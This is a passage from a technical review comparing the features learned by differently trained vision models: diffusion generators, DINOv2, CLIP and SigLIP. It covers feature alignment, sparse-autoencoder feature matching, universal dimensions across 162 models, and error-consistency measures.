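X contains the current patch representations of an image, and Y contains those from an earlier stage of training, all scaled to length 1. The loss preserves the similarities between patches but lets the representations rotate. In one test, it raised the score for labelling every pixel from 50.3 to 55.7, while ImageNet accuracy fell slightly, from 88.2% to 88.0%. An image-only loss can therefore restore spatial features that long image-only training has damaged.

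### Combining captions with self-supervision

*SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) added several objectives to SigLIP's loss. From the start, a decoder learned to write captions and to locate the objects they mention. For the last 20% of training, the encoder was also trained to match, from a small crop, a teacher's representation of the whole image, as in DINO, and to predict the teacher's representations of hidden patches.

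For models of the same size at the same resolution, accuracy at classifying ImageNet images without a trained probe rose from 82.2% to 83.2%. With a probe, the score for labelling every pixel rose from 37.6 to 41.8, and the error in estimating depth fell from 0.576 to 0.493. The largest gain was in finding the object that a phrase describes, where accuracy rose from 67.3% to 86.0% for models of a different size.

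Tschannen and colleagues also changed the training data, so these gains don't measure the effect of the added losses alone. The improvement in locating objects probably came from the decoder, because LocCa, an earlier model trained with the same decoder tasks, reached 88.3%. The self-supervised losses more likely produced the better pixel labels and depth estimates, since their purpose was to improve the patch features.

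Another option is to train one encoder to imitate several others, as AM-RADIO does with CLIP, DINOv2 and SAM, a model trained to outline objects. In Siméoni and colleagues' tests, AM-RADIO scored 53.0 for labelling every pixel and 88.0% on ImageNet, better than DINOv2 on both. SAM's human-checked outlines may account for part of the gain.

Language supervision can also be added after image-only training. Gjølbye and colleagues fine-tuned ten image-only encoders to match photographs with captions, using only photographs in which they had detected no text. In the 0.8-billion-parameter DINOv3, the share of synonyms found with four printed images per word rose from about 2% to 11%, although the model became worse at finding capitals. The other nine encoders changed very little. Captions may therefore have made existing knowledge of words easier to extract, but the experiment can't rule out that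 DINOv3 learned some of it during fine-tuning.

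## Do image generators learn the same features as image encoders?

Diffusion models learn features that can be used to identify objects fairly well, and these features resemble DINOv2's more closely than MAE's do. The features they share with DINOv2 seem to come mainly from its shallower layers. Even this partial similarity is surprising given how diffusion models are trained. They learn to remove noise from images, with a loss that applies at every position, as in masked image modelling, and has no term comparing one image with another. One might expect this training to produce features like MAE's, with a lot of local detail but little that helps a linear probe name the object.

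### Reading features out of a diffusion model

Researchers usually obtain a representation from a diffusion model in three steps:

1. They mix the image with random noise at a chosen level, because the network has only learned to process noisy images.
2. They run the network on the result once, as if for a single denoising step.
3. They record the numbers in a middle layer, and average them over all positions if they need one vector for the whole image.

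The noise level matters because a model can often clean up a slightly noisy image using local texture alone, but not a very noisy one. In *Emergent Correspondence from Image Diffusion*, Tang, Jia and colleagues (2023) found that more noise and earlier layers gave features that reflected an object's meaning, while less noise and later layers gave more detail. Too much noise destroyed even the object's structure.

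The choice of layer matters because the last layers have to produce the output, pixel by pixel. Many diffusion models are U-Nets, convolutional networks that shrink an image to a coarse grid and then enlarge it again. *Denoising Diffusion Autoencoders are Unified Self-supervised Learners* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested combinations of layer and noise level on CIFAR-10. Linear probes worked best halfway through the enlarging stage, with a little noise added to the image. Diffusion transformers, which are built like vision transformers, show a similar pattern. *Representation Alignment for Generation* (Yu, Kwak and colleagues, 2024) found that probe accuracy in a 28-layer diffusion transformer called SiT peaked at layer 20 and then fell quickly.

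More recent results suggest that choosing the noise level needs more care than choosing the exact layer. *Evaluating the Representation Space of Diffusion Models via Self-Supervised Principles* (2026) found that, with enough training data, the range of noise levels with semantic features hardly shifted between middle layers. But the best level differs between models. In *Should We Skip Diffusion?* (2026), two related designs had their best ImageNet probe results at noise levels of 0.05 and 0.15. Comparing every model at one noise level can therefore underrate some of them.

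### How good are the features?

Xiang and colleagues' best diffusion model reached 95.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a linear probe. A somewhat smaller SimCLR network reached 94.0%, and a larger one reached 96.4%. On Tiny-ImageNet, the diffusion model reached 50.0%, while a SimCLR ResNet-50 with fewer parameters reached 53.5%. Yu and colleagues note that Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also found that a diffusion model's intermediate features can separate classes.

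Better image generators usually had better features, but feature quality did not closely track image quality. When Xiang and colleagues cut the number of noise levels in training from 1,000 to 64, the model could no longer generate meaningful images, yet its best probe accuracy fell by less than three points. They suggest that noise works like data augmentation, since the network has to predict the same clean image from many noisy versions of it.

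Diffusion features are especially good for matching points between images. Given a point on one cat's eye, Tang and colleagues looked for the position in another picture whose features had the highest cosine similarity. They counted a match as correct if it fell within 10% of the object's larger dimension from the right point. On SPair-71k, a standard test with 18 kinds of object, they compared models with roughly the same training data:

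| Training images | Diffusion model, % correct | Encoder, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, without labels | ADM, 52.0 | DINO, 36.7 |
| LAION, with captions | Stable Diffusion, 59.5 | OpenCLIP, 41.4 |

Tang and colleagues conjecture that denoising requires informative features at every pixel, whereas DINO and OpenCLIP (an open version of CLIP) train on whole images. But both diffusion models were U-Nets and both encoders were vision transformers, so the architectures weren't matched.

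### Classification by denoising error

A text-to-image generator can also classify images without a probe. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, did this as follows:

1. Write a caption for each possible class, such as "Samoyed dog" and "Great Pyrenees dog".
2. Add noise to the image.
3. Run the network once with each caption, and compute the squared error of its noise prediction.
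4. Repeat with other noise levels and other random noise, and average the errors for each caption.
5. Choose the caption with the lowest average:

predicted class = the c that minimises the average of ‖noise − prediction(noisy image, c)‖²

The average error approximates −log p(image | caption), up to a constant. If all classes are equally likely beforehand, the caption with the lowest error is the most probable, by Bayes' theorem.

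The errors depend much more on the random noise than on the caption, so every caption has to be tested with the same noise. Suppose the errors for "Samoyed" and "Great Pyrenees" are 0.210 and 0.205 with one sample of noise, and 0.150 and 0.146 with another. "Great Pyrenees" has the lower error both times. But if "Great Pyrenees" were tested only with the first sample and "Samoyed" only with the second, "Samoyed" would have the lower error, 0.150 compared with 0.205.

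With Stable Diffusion, the method classified 61.4% of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 58.2% for a CLIP ResNet-50 and 76.8% for a large OpenCLIP. Li and colleagues also used labels to train a classifier on features from one middle layer of Stable Diffusion, and it reached only 56.6%. Reading a single layer at a single noise level can therefore miss some of the information the whole network can use.

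These models were trained on different data, but Li and colleagues also tested a diffusion transformer trained only on ImageNet, with the class labels as an input. It reached 79.1% accuracy, between a supervised ResNet-101 at 77.7% and a supervised ViT-Base at 81.2%. A generator and a classifier with equal accuracy may still make different errors.

Winoground tests models on pairs of captions that contain the same words in a different order. Stable Diffusion chose correctly for 38.5% of examples and OpenCLIP for 33.0%, while guessing would get 25%. Because Stable Diffusion uses OpenCLIP's text encoder, Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how Stable Diffusion binds words to parts of the image.

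The method is slow, taking about 1,000 seconds to classify one ImageNet picture. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2023) applied the same idea to Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen, and recommended it as a way to study what the models have learned rather than as a practical classifier.

### Stable Diffusion and DINOv2 succeed on different points

DINOv2 is better than DINO at matching points. In *A Tale of Two Features* (2023), DINOv2 matched 55.6% of points on SPair-71k correctly, and Stable Diffusion matched 57.2%. The gap was much larger in some categories. Stable Diffusion led by 53.3% to 24.2% on televisions, while DINOv2 led by 68.2% to 55.0% on people.

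The paper also matched every pixel of an object and measured how abruptly the matches jumped between neighbouring pixels. The score was 10.15 for DINOv2 and 5.90 for Stable Diffusion, compared with 3.40 for the true matches. DINOv2's matches were often accurate but included isolated errors. Stable Diffusion's matches were smoother but could be wrong across the whole object, for example by matching the front of one bus to the back of another.

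Scaling both sets of features to the same length and joining them raised accuracy on SPair-71k to 64.0%. There was room for this gain because the models often succeeded on different points:

| Outcome | Share of cases, % |
|---|---|
| Both correct | 39.7 |
| Only DINOv2 correct | 15.8 |
| Only Stable Diffusion correct | 15.3 |
| Both wrong | 29.2 |

Exactly one model was right in 31% of cases. If their successes were unrelated, the figure would be about 49%, so the models also had a good deal in common, or at least tended to fail on the same points.

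*A Tale of Two Features* suggests two causes for the difference but leaves them untested for lack of resources. DINOv2's augmentations may teach it to ignore position, and the convolutions in Stable Diffusion's U-Net may preserve local structure. The models' training also differed in that only Stable Diffusion learned from captions.

*Deconstructing Denoising Diffusion Models for Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) tested where a diffusion model's useful features come from by removing or replacing its parts until it largely resembled a classical denoising autoencoder, an older network that restores corrupted inputs. The simplified model was still competitive with other self-supervised methods. The critical component was adding noise to a compressed, low-dimensional version of the image instead of to the pixels. Much of the usefulness of diffusion features may therefore not depend on the components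 designed for generating images.

### Pulling a generator's features towards an encoder's

Yu and colleagues measured the similarity between SiT and DINOv2 using a variant of CKA that counts only pairs of images that are among each other's ten nearest neighbours in both networks. SiT was more similar to DINOv2 than MAE was, but less similar than MoCo v3 was, even after 7 million training steps. Its similarity to DINOv2 increased with model size and training time.

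They then tried to close the gap during training. Their method, representation alignment or REPA, shows the clean image to a frozen encoder and the noisy image to the generator, and adds a term to the generator's loss:

loss = denoising loss − λ · average over patches of cos(y, h(x))

Here y is the encoder's representation of a patch, x is the generator's representation of the same patch at a chosen layer, and h is a small network, used only during training, that maps between them.

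Yu and colleagues measured image quality by FID, which compares the statistics of a trained classifier's features on real and generated images. Lower scores are better. The largest SiT reached an FID of 8.3 after 7 million training steps. With REPA, it reached 7.9 after 400,000 steps, 17.5 times fewer. These counts don't include training the encoder.

The next table shows results with different encoders for a smaller SiT trained for 400,000 steps. The last column is the ImageNet accuracy of a linear probe on the generator's aligned layer.

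| Encoder | Encoder's training images | FID | Probe accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18.8 | – |
| MAE | ImageNet | 12.5 | 57.3 |
| DINO | ImageNet | 11.9 | 59.3 |
| MoCo v3 | ImageNet | 11.9 | 63.0 |
| CLIP | 400 million, with captions | 11.0 | 67.2 |
| SigLIP | 4 billion, with captions | 10.2 | 68.8 |
| DINOv2 | 142 million | 10.0 | 68.1 |

Extra data can't explain all of the gain, because MAE, DINO and MoCo v3 learned from the same ImageNet photographs as the generator. Their training objectives produced features that denoising had not yet produced from those photographs.

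### What does faster training prove?

One of Yu and colleagues' REPA experiments is evidence that generating and recognising images do not require the same features. Aligning layer 16 instead of layer 8 raised probe accuracy from 68.1% to 71.1% but worsened FID from 10.0 to 12.1. They suggest that a generator needs the layers after the aligned one for fine detail.

*What matters for Representation Alignment* (2025) concluded that the encoder's information speeds up training through its spatial structure, meaning how the patches of an image relate to one another, rather than through global information about what the image shows. A measure of spatial structure predicted the generator's FID much better than the encoder's linear probe accuracy did. The paper then modified REPA to pass on more of this structure, mainly by replacing h with a convolution and increasing the contrast between patches.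 According to *Beyond Point-Wise Matching* (2026), these changes lowered the largest SiT's FID after 400,000 steps from 7.9 to 7.52, and its own method, which also aligns structure, lowered it to 7.17.

*What Visual Generators Need from Teachers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct evidence on which features image generators and encoders share. Most of a deep layer in the encoder DINOv2 can be predicted from the layers below it, so the paper isolates what each layer adds. It then tests how much of that addition a linear map can recover from SiT, a generator, trained without alignment, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

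The score was about 0.2 for layer 3 of DINOv2 but stayed below 0.05 for layers 9 and 12, even after 400,000 steps. The score for layer 12 as a whole was still 0.18, because that layer carries information from the shallower ones. A similarity score between a generator and DINOv2's final layer can therefore come almost entirely from features that DINOv2 computed in much earlier layers. The pattern held for larger SiTs and with SigLIP as the encoder, but was weaker with MAE, which also learns by reconstruction.

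Wang and colleagues also did 14 short training runs, each aligning one layer of a small SiT with one target from DINOv2. The more similar the two were beforehand, as measured by CKA, the less alignment helped (rank correlation −0.85). The benefit had a correlation of 0.92 with the share of the target that SiT had not yet learned. Aligning with one target that SiT could already recover made the images slightly worse. So a large speed-up is evidence that the generator lacked the encoder's features. It also shows that a generator can use those features, but not that it would eventually have learned them without alignment.

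*No Other Representation Component Is Needed* (2025) argues that a diffusion transformer can guide its own representations during training, without an outside encoder.

### Can one representation serve both purposes?

Most large diffusion models work on a compressed version of the image, produced by an autoencoder trained to reconstruct pixels. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) replaced this autoencoder's encoder with a frozen recognition encoder and trained a decoder to turn its features back into pixels. The diffusion model then learns to generate these features, which required a wider network, a different noise schedule and a decoder trained to tolerate noise. The system reached an FID of 1.51 (lower is better), or 1.13 with guidance, a sampling technique that makes images fit their class more closely. An encoder trained for recognition can therefore keep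 enough detail for realistic pictures, although its features are commonly thought too abstract.

Even a diffusion model that works entirely in an encoder's feature space doesn't automatically learn good features in its own layers. *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) found that adding REPA still helped, even when the same encoder supplied both the feature space and REPA's targets. According to the paper, the autoencoder provides a semantically rich space, and REPA improves the spatial structure of the diffusion model's intermediate layers.

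*Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners* (2026) fine-tunes Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro to follow instructions for visual understanding tasks, and argues that training to generate images had already taught the model the representations it needed. Fine-tuning can show that this knowledge is easy to extract from a generator, but an encoder could still represent it differently.

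Unified models, which both interpret and generate images, can be designed to use the same representation for both tasks. *HiUni* (2026) uses one vision transformer for the clean images it interprets and the noisy images it is generating, and passes both through the same main network. Only the output stages differ. But its vision transformer had already learned to work with a language model, so we can't tell from this design what features training on generation alone would have produced.

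A model that both understands and generates images also doesn't necessarily use the same information for both tasks. *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026), a survey, reports that such unified models commonly have a separate diffusion decoder for images. *DiFuse* (2026) adds features from a unified model's diffusion branch to the visual tokens that the model uses for understanding, to improve its spatial reasoning. This can help only if the diffusion branch contains spatial information that the visual tokens lack or make hard to use.

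## Which individual features do differently trained vision models share?

Researchers also break representations into separate features and match those features across models, because scores such as CKA don't identify what two models have in common. How much sharing they find depends partly on what they count as a feature.

### Matching single neurons

*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) treated each neuron as a feature. It compared five image encoders (a supervised ResNet-50, two DINO models, MAE and CLIP) with three generative adversarial networks, or GANs, an older kind of image generator. The method had four steps:

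1. Generate 1,600 images with a GAN and run them through the encoders.
2. Correlate the responses of each GAN neuron with those of each encoder neuron, across all images and positions.
3. Keep a pair only if each neuron is among the other's five closest matches.
4. Keep the GAN neurons that have a partner in every encoder, and group those that respond alike.

This typically left about 50 shared concepts. For pictures of people holding a tench (a fish), the concepts included the person's head, hand and shirt, as well as contours and shading. Models trained with very different losses therefore have some neurons in common. The method can't show how much they don't share, because it misses any feature that the GAN lacks or that a model spreads over several neurons. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) shows similar matches between diffusion transformers and OpenCLIP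 encoders at five model sizes.

### One dictionary for three models

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder instead rewrites a representation x as a few active features from a large dictionary D:

code = TopK(W(x − b)), reconstruction = code · D

Training adjusts W, b and D to minimise the difference between x and its reconstruction. TopK sets all but the K largest values to zero. A feature "fires" on an image patch when its value in the code exceeds a threshold.

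In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder with a shared code of 6,144 features for DINOv2, SigLIP and a vision transformer trained to classify ImageNet. Each model has its own encoder W and decoder D. Each training step picks one model at random, encodes its final patch tokens and reconstructs the patch tokens of all three models from the resulting code. A feature lowers the total error most if it corresponds to something all three models represent.

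Thasarathan and colleagues scored sharing in two ways. The first is firing entropy:

entropy = −Σ p log p / log 3

Here p is each model's share of the feature's firings. A feature that fires 300 times in each model scores 1. One that fires 300 times in two models and never in the third scores log 2/log 3, or 0.63, and one that fires in a single model scores 0. The actual scores clustered around 1 and 0.6, with more than 1,000 features near 1 and few below 0.2.

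A feature can fire equally often in all three models but on different patches. The second score is therefore the share of a feature's firings in one model that also occur in the other two on the same patch. That share was above one half for roughly the first hundred features. Overall, it was 34% for SigLIP, 33% for the classifier and 27% for DINOv2.

The shared features included colours, curves, thin wiry objects, bolts, dog faces and the open jaws of animals. Some features fired only in DINOv2:

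- lines converging towards a vanishing point, and scenes viewed at an angle;
- groups of objects at different depths, and ground sloping uphill;
- the corners and top faces of boxes, and the brims of domes.

Features found only in SigLIP responded to both objects and related text or symbols. One fired for star shapes and the word "star", and another for musical instruments and written music notes. These features resemble the multimodal neurons in CLIP. Thasarathan and colleagues attribute DINOv2's geometric features to its training on different views of an image and on images with hidden patches, and SigLIP's features to its training on captions. Both explanations are plausible, but the models also learned from different images.

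The small number of model-specific features is weaker evidence of convergence than it seems, because the training method favours shared features. A feature that helps reconstruct only DINOv2's activations competes for a place in the code with features that help reconstruct the activations of all three models.

### Countries, accidents and pools

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (2025), Stevens, Chao and colleagues used ImageNet pictures to train one autoencoder for CLIP and another for DINOv2, each with 24,576 features. One CLIP feature responded to pictures of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana Beach, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. Another responded to the Brandenburg Gate, German football shirts and Oktoberfest. A third responded to crashed cars, crashed planes and cartoons of crashes.

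Stevens and colleagues then looked for the closest features in DINOv2. One fired on the Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet pictures that activated it most were of lamps. The closest match to the accident feature didn't fire reliably on accidents. They concluded that language supervision gives CLIP cultural and abstract concepts that purely visual training doesn't provide.

They also showed that some autoencoder features affect a model's output. Suppressing a "blue feathers" feature in CLIP changed a classifier's answer from blue jay to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. Suppressing "sand" in DINOv2 changed the labels of sandy patches to "earth, ground" and "water" and left other patches almost unchanged. These experiments validate the method, but they don't test whether DINOv2 lacks a concept of Brazil. The evidence for that claim comes from selected examples inspected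 by hand, in two models trained on different data.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct sign of language's influence. The researchers arranged features into a hierarchy by checking which general feature tends to be active whenever a more specific one is. In CLIP, a feature for "pool" sat above features for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards tables. The English word connects these things much better than their appearance does, so Grandien and colleagues attribute the grouping to captions. CLIP also grouped angels with birds, but a model could learn that from wings and feathers alone.

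### Why a missing match is weak evidence

Two autoencoders can find different features even in the same model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. They matched the features one to one and counted a match as shared if its cosine similarity was at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the dictionary. The two autoencoders shared 42% of their features in the small language model Pythia 160M, and 30% in Llama 3 8B with a dictionary of 131,000 features.

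Adding more autoencoders to the comparison increased the share of matched features only slightly. With nine autoencoders trained on Pythia from different seeds, about 35% of an autoencoder's features still appeared in none of the other eight. Many unmatched features were meaningless, but others had clear interpretations, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. An autoencoder can therefore miss a real feature by chance.

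If vision models behave similarly, a search for CLIP's Brazil feature in DINOv2 could fail even if DINOv2 represented Brazil in the same way. The risk may be smaller for Stevens and colleagues than for Thasarathan and colleagues, because Stevens's team used an older sparse autoencoder design with a penalty on active features, which Paulo and Belrose found to be more stable than TopK. A linear probe for Brazilian images in DINOv2 would be a stronger test than either team's method.

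Thasarathan and colleagues also compared their joint autoencoder with ones trained separately on each model. They found matches for 38% of its features in the classifier's autoencoder, 26% in DINOv2's and 23% in SigLIP's, and suggest that joint training uncovers features that separate training misses. But their baseline was random vectors, not a second autoencoder with a different seed, so some of the mismatch may be due to differences between seeds.

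*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that the features that reappear across autoencoders trained with different random seeds carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable features matter little individually, but together they reflect low-dimensional structure that does reappear. Each autoencoder divides that structure into features differently.

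For example, three features pointing at 0, 120 and 240 degrees can describe any point in a plane, and so can three at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. The closest directions in the two sets are 60 degrees apart, a cosine of 0.5. Two autoencoders that learned these sets would share no features by Paulo and Belrose's threshold, although they describe the same plane.

### Fifty dimensions from each of 162 models

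A coarser description is easier to reproduce. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, ran 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object, through 162 models. From each model's second-to-last layer, they computed a table S of similarities between all pairs of photographs, and approximated it as

S ≈ WWᵀ, with no negative numbers in W

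W has a row for each photograph and 50 columns, or dimensions. If two photographs score 0.8 and 0.6 on an "animal" dimension, 0.1 and 0.3 on a "green" one, and 0 on the rest, their estimated similarity is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.51. Because no dimension can cancel out another, photographs that score high on the same dimension tend to have something in common.

To measure how universal a dimension is, Mahner and colleagues matched the dimensions of each pair of models one to one and computed the squared cosine between matched dimensions. After correcting for chance, they averaged each dimension's score over the other 161 models. The highest average was 0.54. For comparison, the median score between repeated factorisations of a single model was 0.84, but this baseline doesn't include the effect of retraining the network from another seed.

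Crowdsourced raters then looked at the 64 top photographs for each of 1,059 representative dimensions. They judged whether the pictures shared a concept, a visual property, both or neither:

- Among the least universal dimensions, the most common label for 78% was "neither".
- Among the most universal, this fell to 4%, and 80% involved a concept, with or without a shared visual property.

Individual raters often disagreed, but a test without raters gave the same result. Dimensions tended to be more universal the better they could be predicted from a language model's representations of the object names (rank correlation 0.62). The correlation was zero when the predictions used simple image statistics such as colour and contrast.

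The shared dimensions also come from training. When compared with the trained models, untrained networks scored an average of 0.047, close to the 0.030 for random noise, while trained models averaged 0.196. Untrained networks shared dimensions with one another, with an average score of 0.223, but these were mostly different from the ones that trained models share.

Models with more universal dimensions better predicted activity in monkeys' visual cortex and which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out. The less universal dimensions also carry information, since removing one damaged the reconstruction of a model's similarity table about as much as removing a universal one (the correlation between universality and damage was 0.01). By contrast, Thasarathan and colleagues found that features that often fire together in all three models tended to contribute more to reconstruction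 (correlation 0.63). Part of that correlation may be automatic, since a feature that fires more often tends to score higher on both measures.

### Does the objective affect how much a model shares?

Mahner and colleagues averaged the scores of each model's 50 dimensions. This average was unrelated to ImageNet accuracy (rank correlation −0.04, 101 models) or to model size. They then compared groups of models that differed mainly in one respect. In the table, ω² is the estimated share of the variation between models that the grouping explains, and g is the difference between two group averages in standard deviations.

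| What differs | Models | What is the same | Effect | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training task (Taskonomy) | 23 | ResNet-50, training images | ω² = 0.60 | below 0.001 |
| "Contrastive" or other self-supervised objective | 10 | ResNet-50, ImageNet | g = 1.76 | 0.065 |
| SimCLR, CLIP or both losses (SLIP) | 9 | Vision transformers, training images | ω² = 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Architecture | 64 | Classification, ImageNet | ω² = 0.07 | 0.33 |
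| ImageNet or the larger ImageNet-21k | 12 | Architecture family | g = −0.18 | above 0.99 |

They conclude that no single factor, including the objective, accounts for universality. The first row shows that the objective can still matter a lot. The Taskonomy networks learned different tasks from the same images, and those that classified objects or scenes had the most universal dimensions, followed by those trained on 3D, geometric and 2D tasks. The network trained on denoising came last. But all of these networks scored low compared with the full collection.

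The next two rows are inconclusive. The effects are large, with a difference of 1.76 standard deviations in one and 38% of the variation explained by the objective in the other, but nine or ten models are too few to distinguish such effects reliably from chance. The p values also include a correction for multiple tests, which appears to multiply them by five. Without it, the p value for the self-supervised comparison would be about 0.013.

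That comparison also doesn't isolate contrastive learning. The "contrastive" group includes Barlow Twins, which is non-contrastive, and two clustering methods. The other group is mostly older tasks, such as predicting an image's rotation or putting shuffled pieces in order. In the SLIP comparison, CLIP had the lowest average, so there is no sign that captions make a model's features more universal.

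Mahner and colleagues tested nine models that had received extra training to match human similarity judgements, and found that the training had made eight of them more universal.

The collection contains no masked image models, such as MAE or BEiT, although their representations diverge earliest from those of view-matching models. An average score also measures only how much a model shares, not what it shares. If CLIP had a dimension for printed words that no other model had, and DINO had one for perspective, both dimensions would count as model-specific and the two models could have the same average. The objective could therefore determine which unusual features a model learns without changing how many it has.

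## Do models trained with different objectives make the same mistakes?

Supervised and contrastive networks trained on ImageNet mostly fail on the same images. Language-supervised models such as CLIP make more distinctive mistakes, but they also learned from different images. Two models with the same accuracy can fail on different inputs, and combining them may then correct some of the errors.

### Measuring shared errors

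Two accurate models often agree by chance, simply because both are usually right. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency to correct for this:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of images that both models get right or both get wrong. If the models have accuracies p and q and err independently, expected agreement is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). A score of 1 means the models fail on exactly the same images, 0 means their errors overlap as much as expected by chance, and a negative score means their errors overlap less than that.

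For example, two models with 80% accuracy would agree by chance on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of images. If they agree on 84%, the score is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5. Out of 100 images, both get 72 right and 12 wrong, whereas independent models would both fail on only 4. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) proved that, for equally accurate models, the score is what we would expect if the second model copied the first on that fraction of the images (here, half) and answered independently on the rest.

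### Labels and contrastive learning lead to similar errors

*On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2020) compared 24 supervised convolutional networks with eight contrastive ones, including MoCo and three sizes of SimCLR. All were trained on ImageNet, but with different augmentations. The contrastive networks were ResNet-50s with a linear classifier trained on top.

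The test images were silhouettes, line drawings and "cue-conflict" pictures, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Error consistency between the supervised and contrastive networks was as high as within each group, and much higher than between networks and people. As noise increased, some networks of both kinds also tended to give a single answer whatever the picture showed, "knife" for a supervised ResNet-50 and "clock" for three of the contrastive networks.

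*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) extended the comparison to 52 models and 17 sets of altered images, with 85,120 responses from 90 people. On sketches, most models made similar errors regardless of their architecture or objective. The table shows error consistency between a supervised ResNet-50 and three other supervised networks.

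| Other network | Main difference | Sketches | Stylised images | Line drawings | Silhouettes | Cue conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 (an older convolutional network) | Architecture | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Small vision transformer | Architecture | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| ResNet-50 trained on Stylized ImageNet | Training images | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.27 |

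Changing the training images lowered the score more than changing the architecture did, though only slightly for silhouettes. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks trained on similar data learn the same shortcuts.

They also compared each model's errors with people's. Among ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet, a supervised network scored 0.208, SimCLR 0.179 and the other contrastive networks between 0.138 and 0.177. But another supervised ResNet-50, trained with a different recipe, scored 0.178, so SimCLR differed from the first supervised network no more than the second supervised network did.

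CLIP had the highest score, 0.281. Across all 52 models, errors were significantly more human-like in those trained on larger datasets. The objective had no significant effect overall (p = 0.10), but the effect of dataset size depended on it. To find out why CLIP did so well, Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with labels generated by CLIP, but this hardly made its errors more human-like. A CLIP model with a ResNet-50 as its image encoder also did poorly on most of the altered images, so CLIP's loss can't be the whole explanation.

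### Combining differently trained models

Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that models trained with different objectives make different mistakes. They collected 82 models, mostly with ImageNet accuracies between 74% and 78%, and paired a supervised ResNet-50 with each of the others. For each pair, they measured the share of images that only one of the two models got right. This share was lowest for models that differed only in their starting weights. It was higher for models that differed in training settings, architecture, objective and training data, rising in that order.

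Because of such disagreements, combining models can improve accuracy. When two models disagree, the combined prediction usually follows the more confident one, so accuracy improves if each model tends to be more confident where it is right. The ResNet-50 had 76.5% accuracy, and ALIGN, a language-supervised model similar to CLIP, had 75.5%. Together they reached 83.4%. In another pair, CLIP did better on man-made objects and the ResNet-50 did better on nature. Weaker models could also improve a stronger one. Combining a model that had 82.9% accuracy with several that had at most 77.4% raised accuracy to as much as 86.7%.

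These gains are weak evidence of what the objective does alone, because only two models differed from the ResNet-50 in objective but not in training data, and neither was ALIGN or CLIP. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues note that the models with the most distinctive errors tended to differ in both objective and training data.

### Why high consistency can hide differences

Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or impossible*, offer another way to reconcile the two findings. They tested 11 very different models, including SimCLR, CLIP and a vision transformer, on ImageNet's validation images. They call 46.0% of the images "trivial" because at least ten models classified them correctly, and 11.5% "impossible" because at least ten got them wrong. The models could differ substantially only on the remaining 42.5%.

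Images like these can produce high error consistency even if the models have little in common. Suppose two models are both right on the trivial images and both wrong on the impossible ones. On the rest, each is right half the time, independently of the other. Each model then has an accuracy of 67.25%, so we would expect them to agree on 56.0% of images by chance. They actually agree on 57.5% plus half of the remaining 42.5%, or 78.75%, so their error consistency is 0.52. Yet exactly one of them is right on 21% of the images, so combining them could still improve accuracy considerably.

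When Meding and colleagues removed the trivial and impossible images, error consistency fell, in many cases to nearly zero. Some decrease was inevitable because the models agreed on almost all the removed images, but they could still have agreed on the remaining ones and often did not. High consistency on ImageNet therefore largely reflects the mix of easy and hard images, and is weak evidence that different objectives produce the same classifier.

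### Is CLIP's pattern of mistakes different at equal accuracy?

Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2023), in *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, compared supervised and CLIP versions of a vision transformer and a modern convolutional network. Both supervised models reached 85.5% accuracy on ImageNet, while the CLIP models reached 67.0% and 66.3%. The supervised and CLIP models also differed in their training data.

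To compare types of mistakes, they used images annotated with possible sources of difficulty, such as poor lighting or an object blocking the view:

error ratio = error rate on images with that difficulty / error rate on all images

CLIP had lower error ratios than supervised models, especially for images with unusual shapes or textures, blocked objects or poor lighting. The error ratio is the error rate on one type of image divided by the model's overall error rate. This measure favours less accurate models because a higher overall error rate limits how large the ratio can be. CLIP's overall error rate was 33%, so its ratio can't exceed 3.0, while a supervised model with an error rate of 14.5% could reach 6.9. A lower ratio therefore doesn't mean that CLIP makes fewer mistakes on dark images, or that its mistakes would differ from a supervised model's if both were equally accurate.

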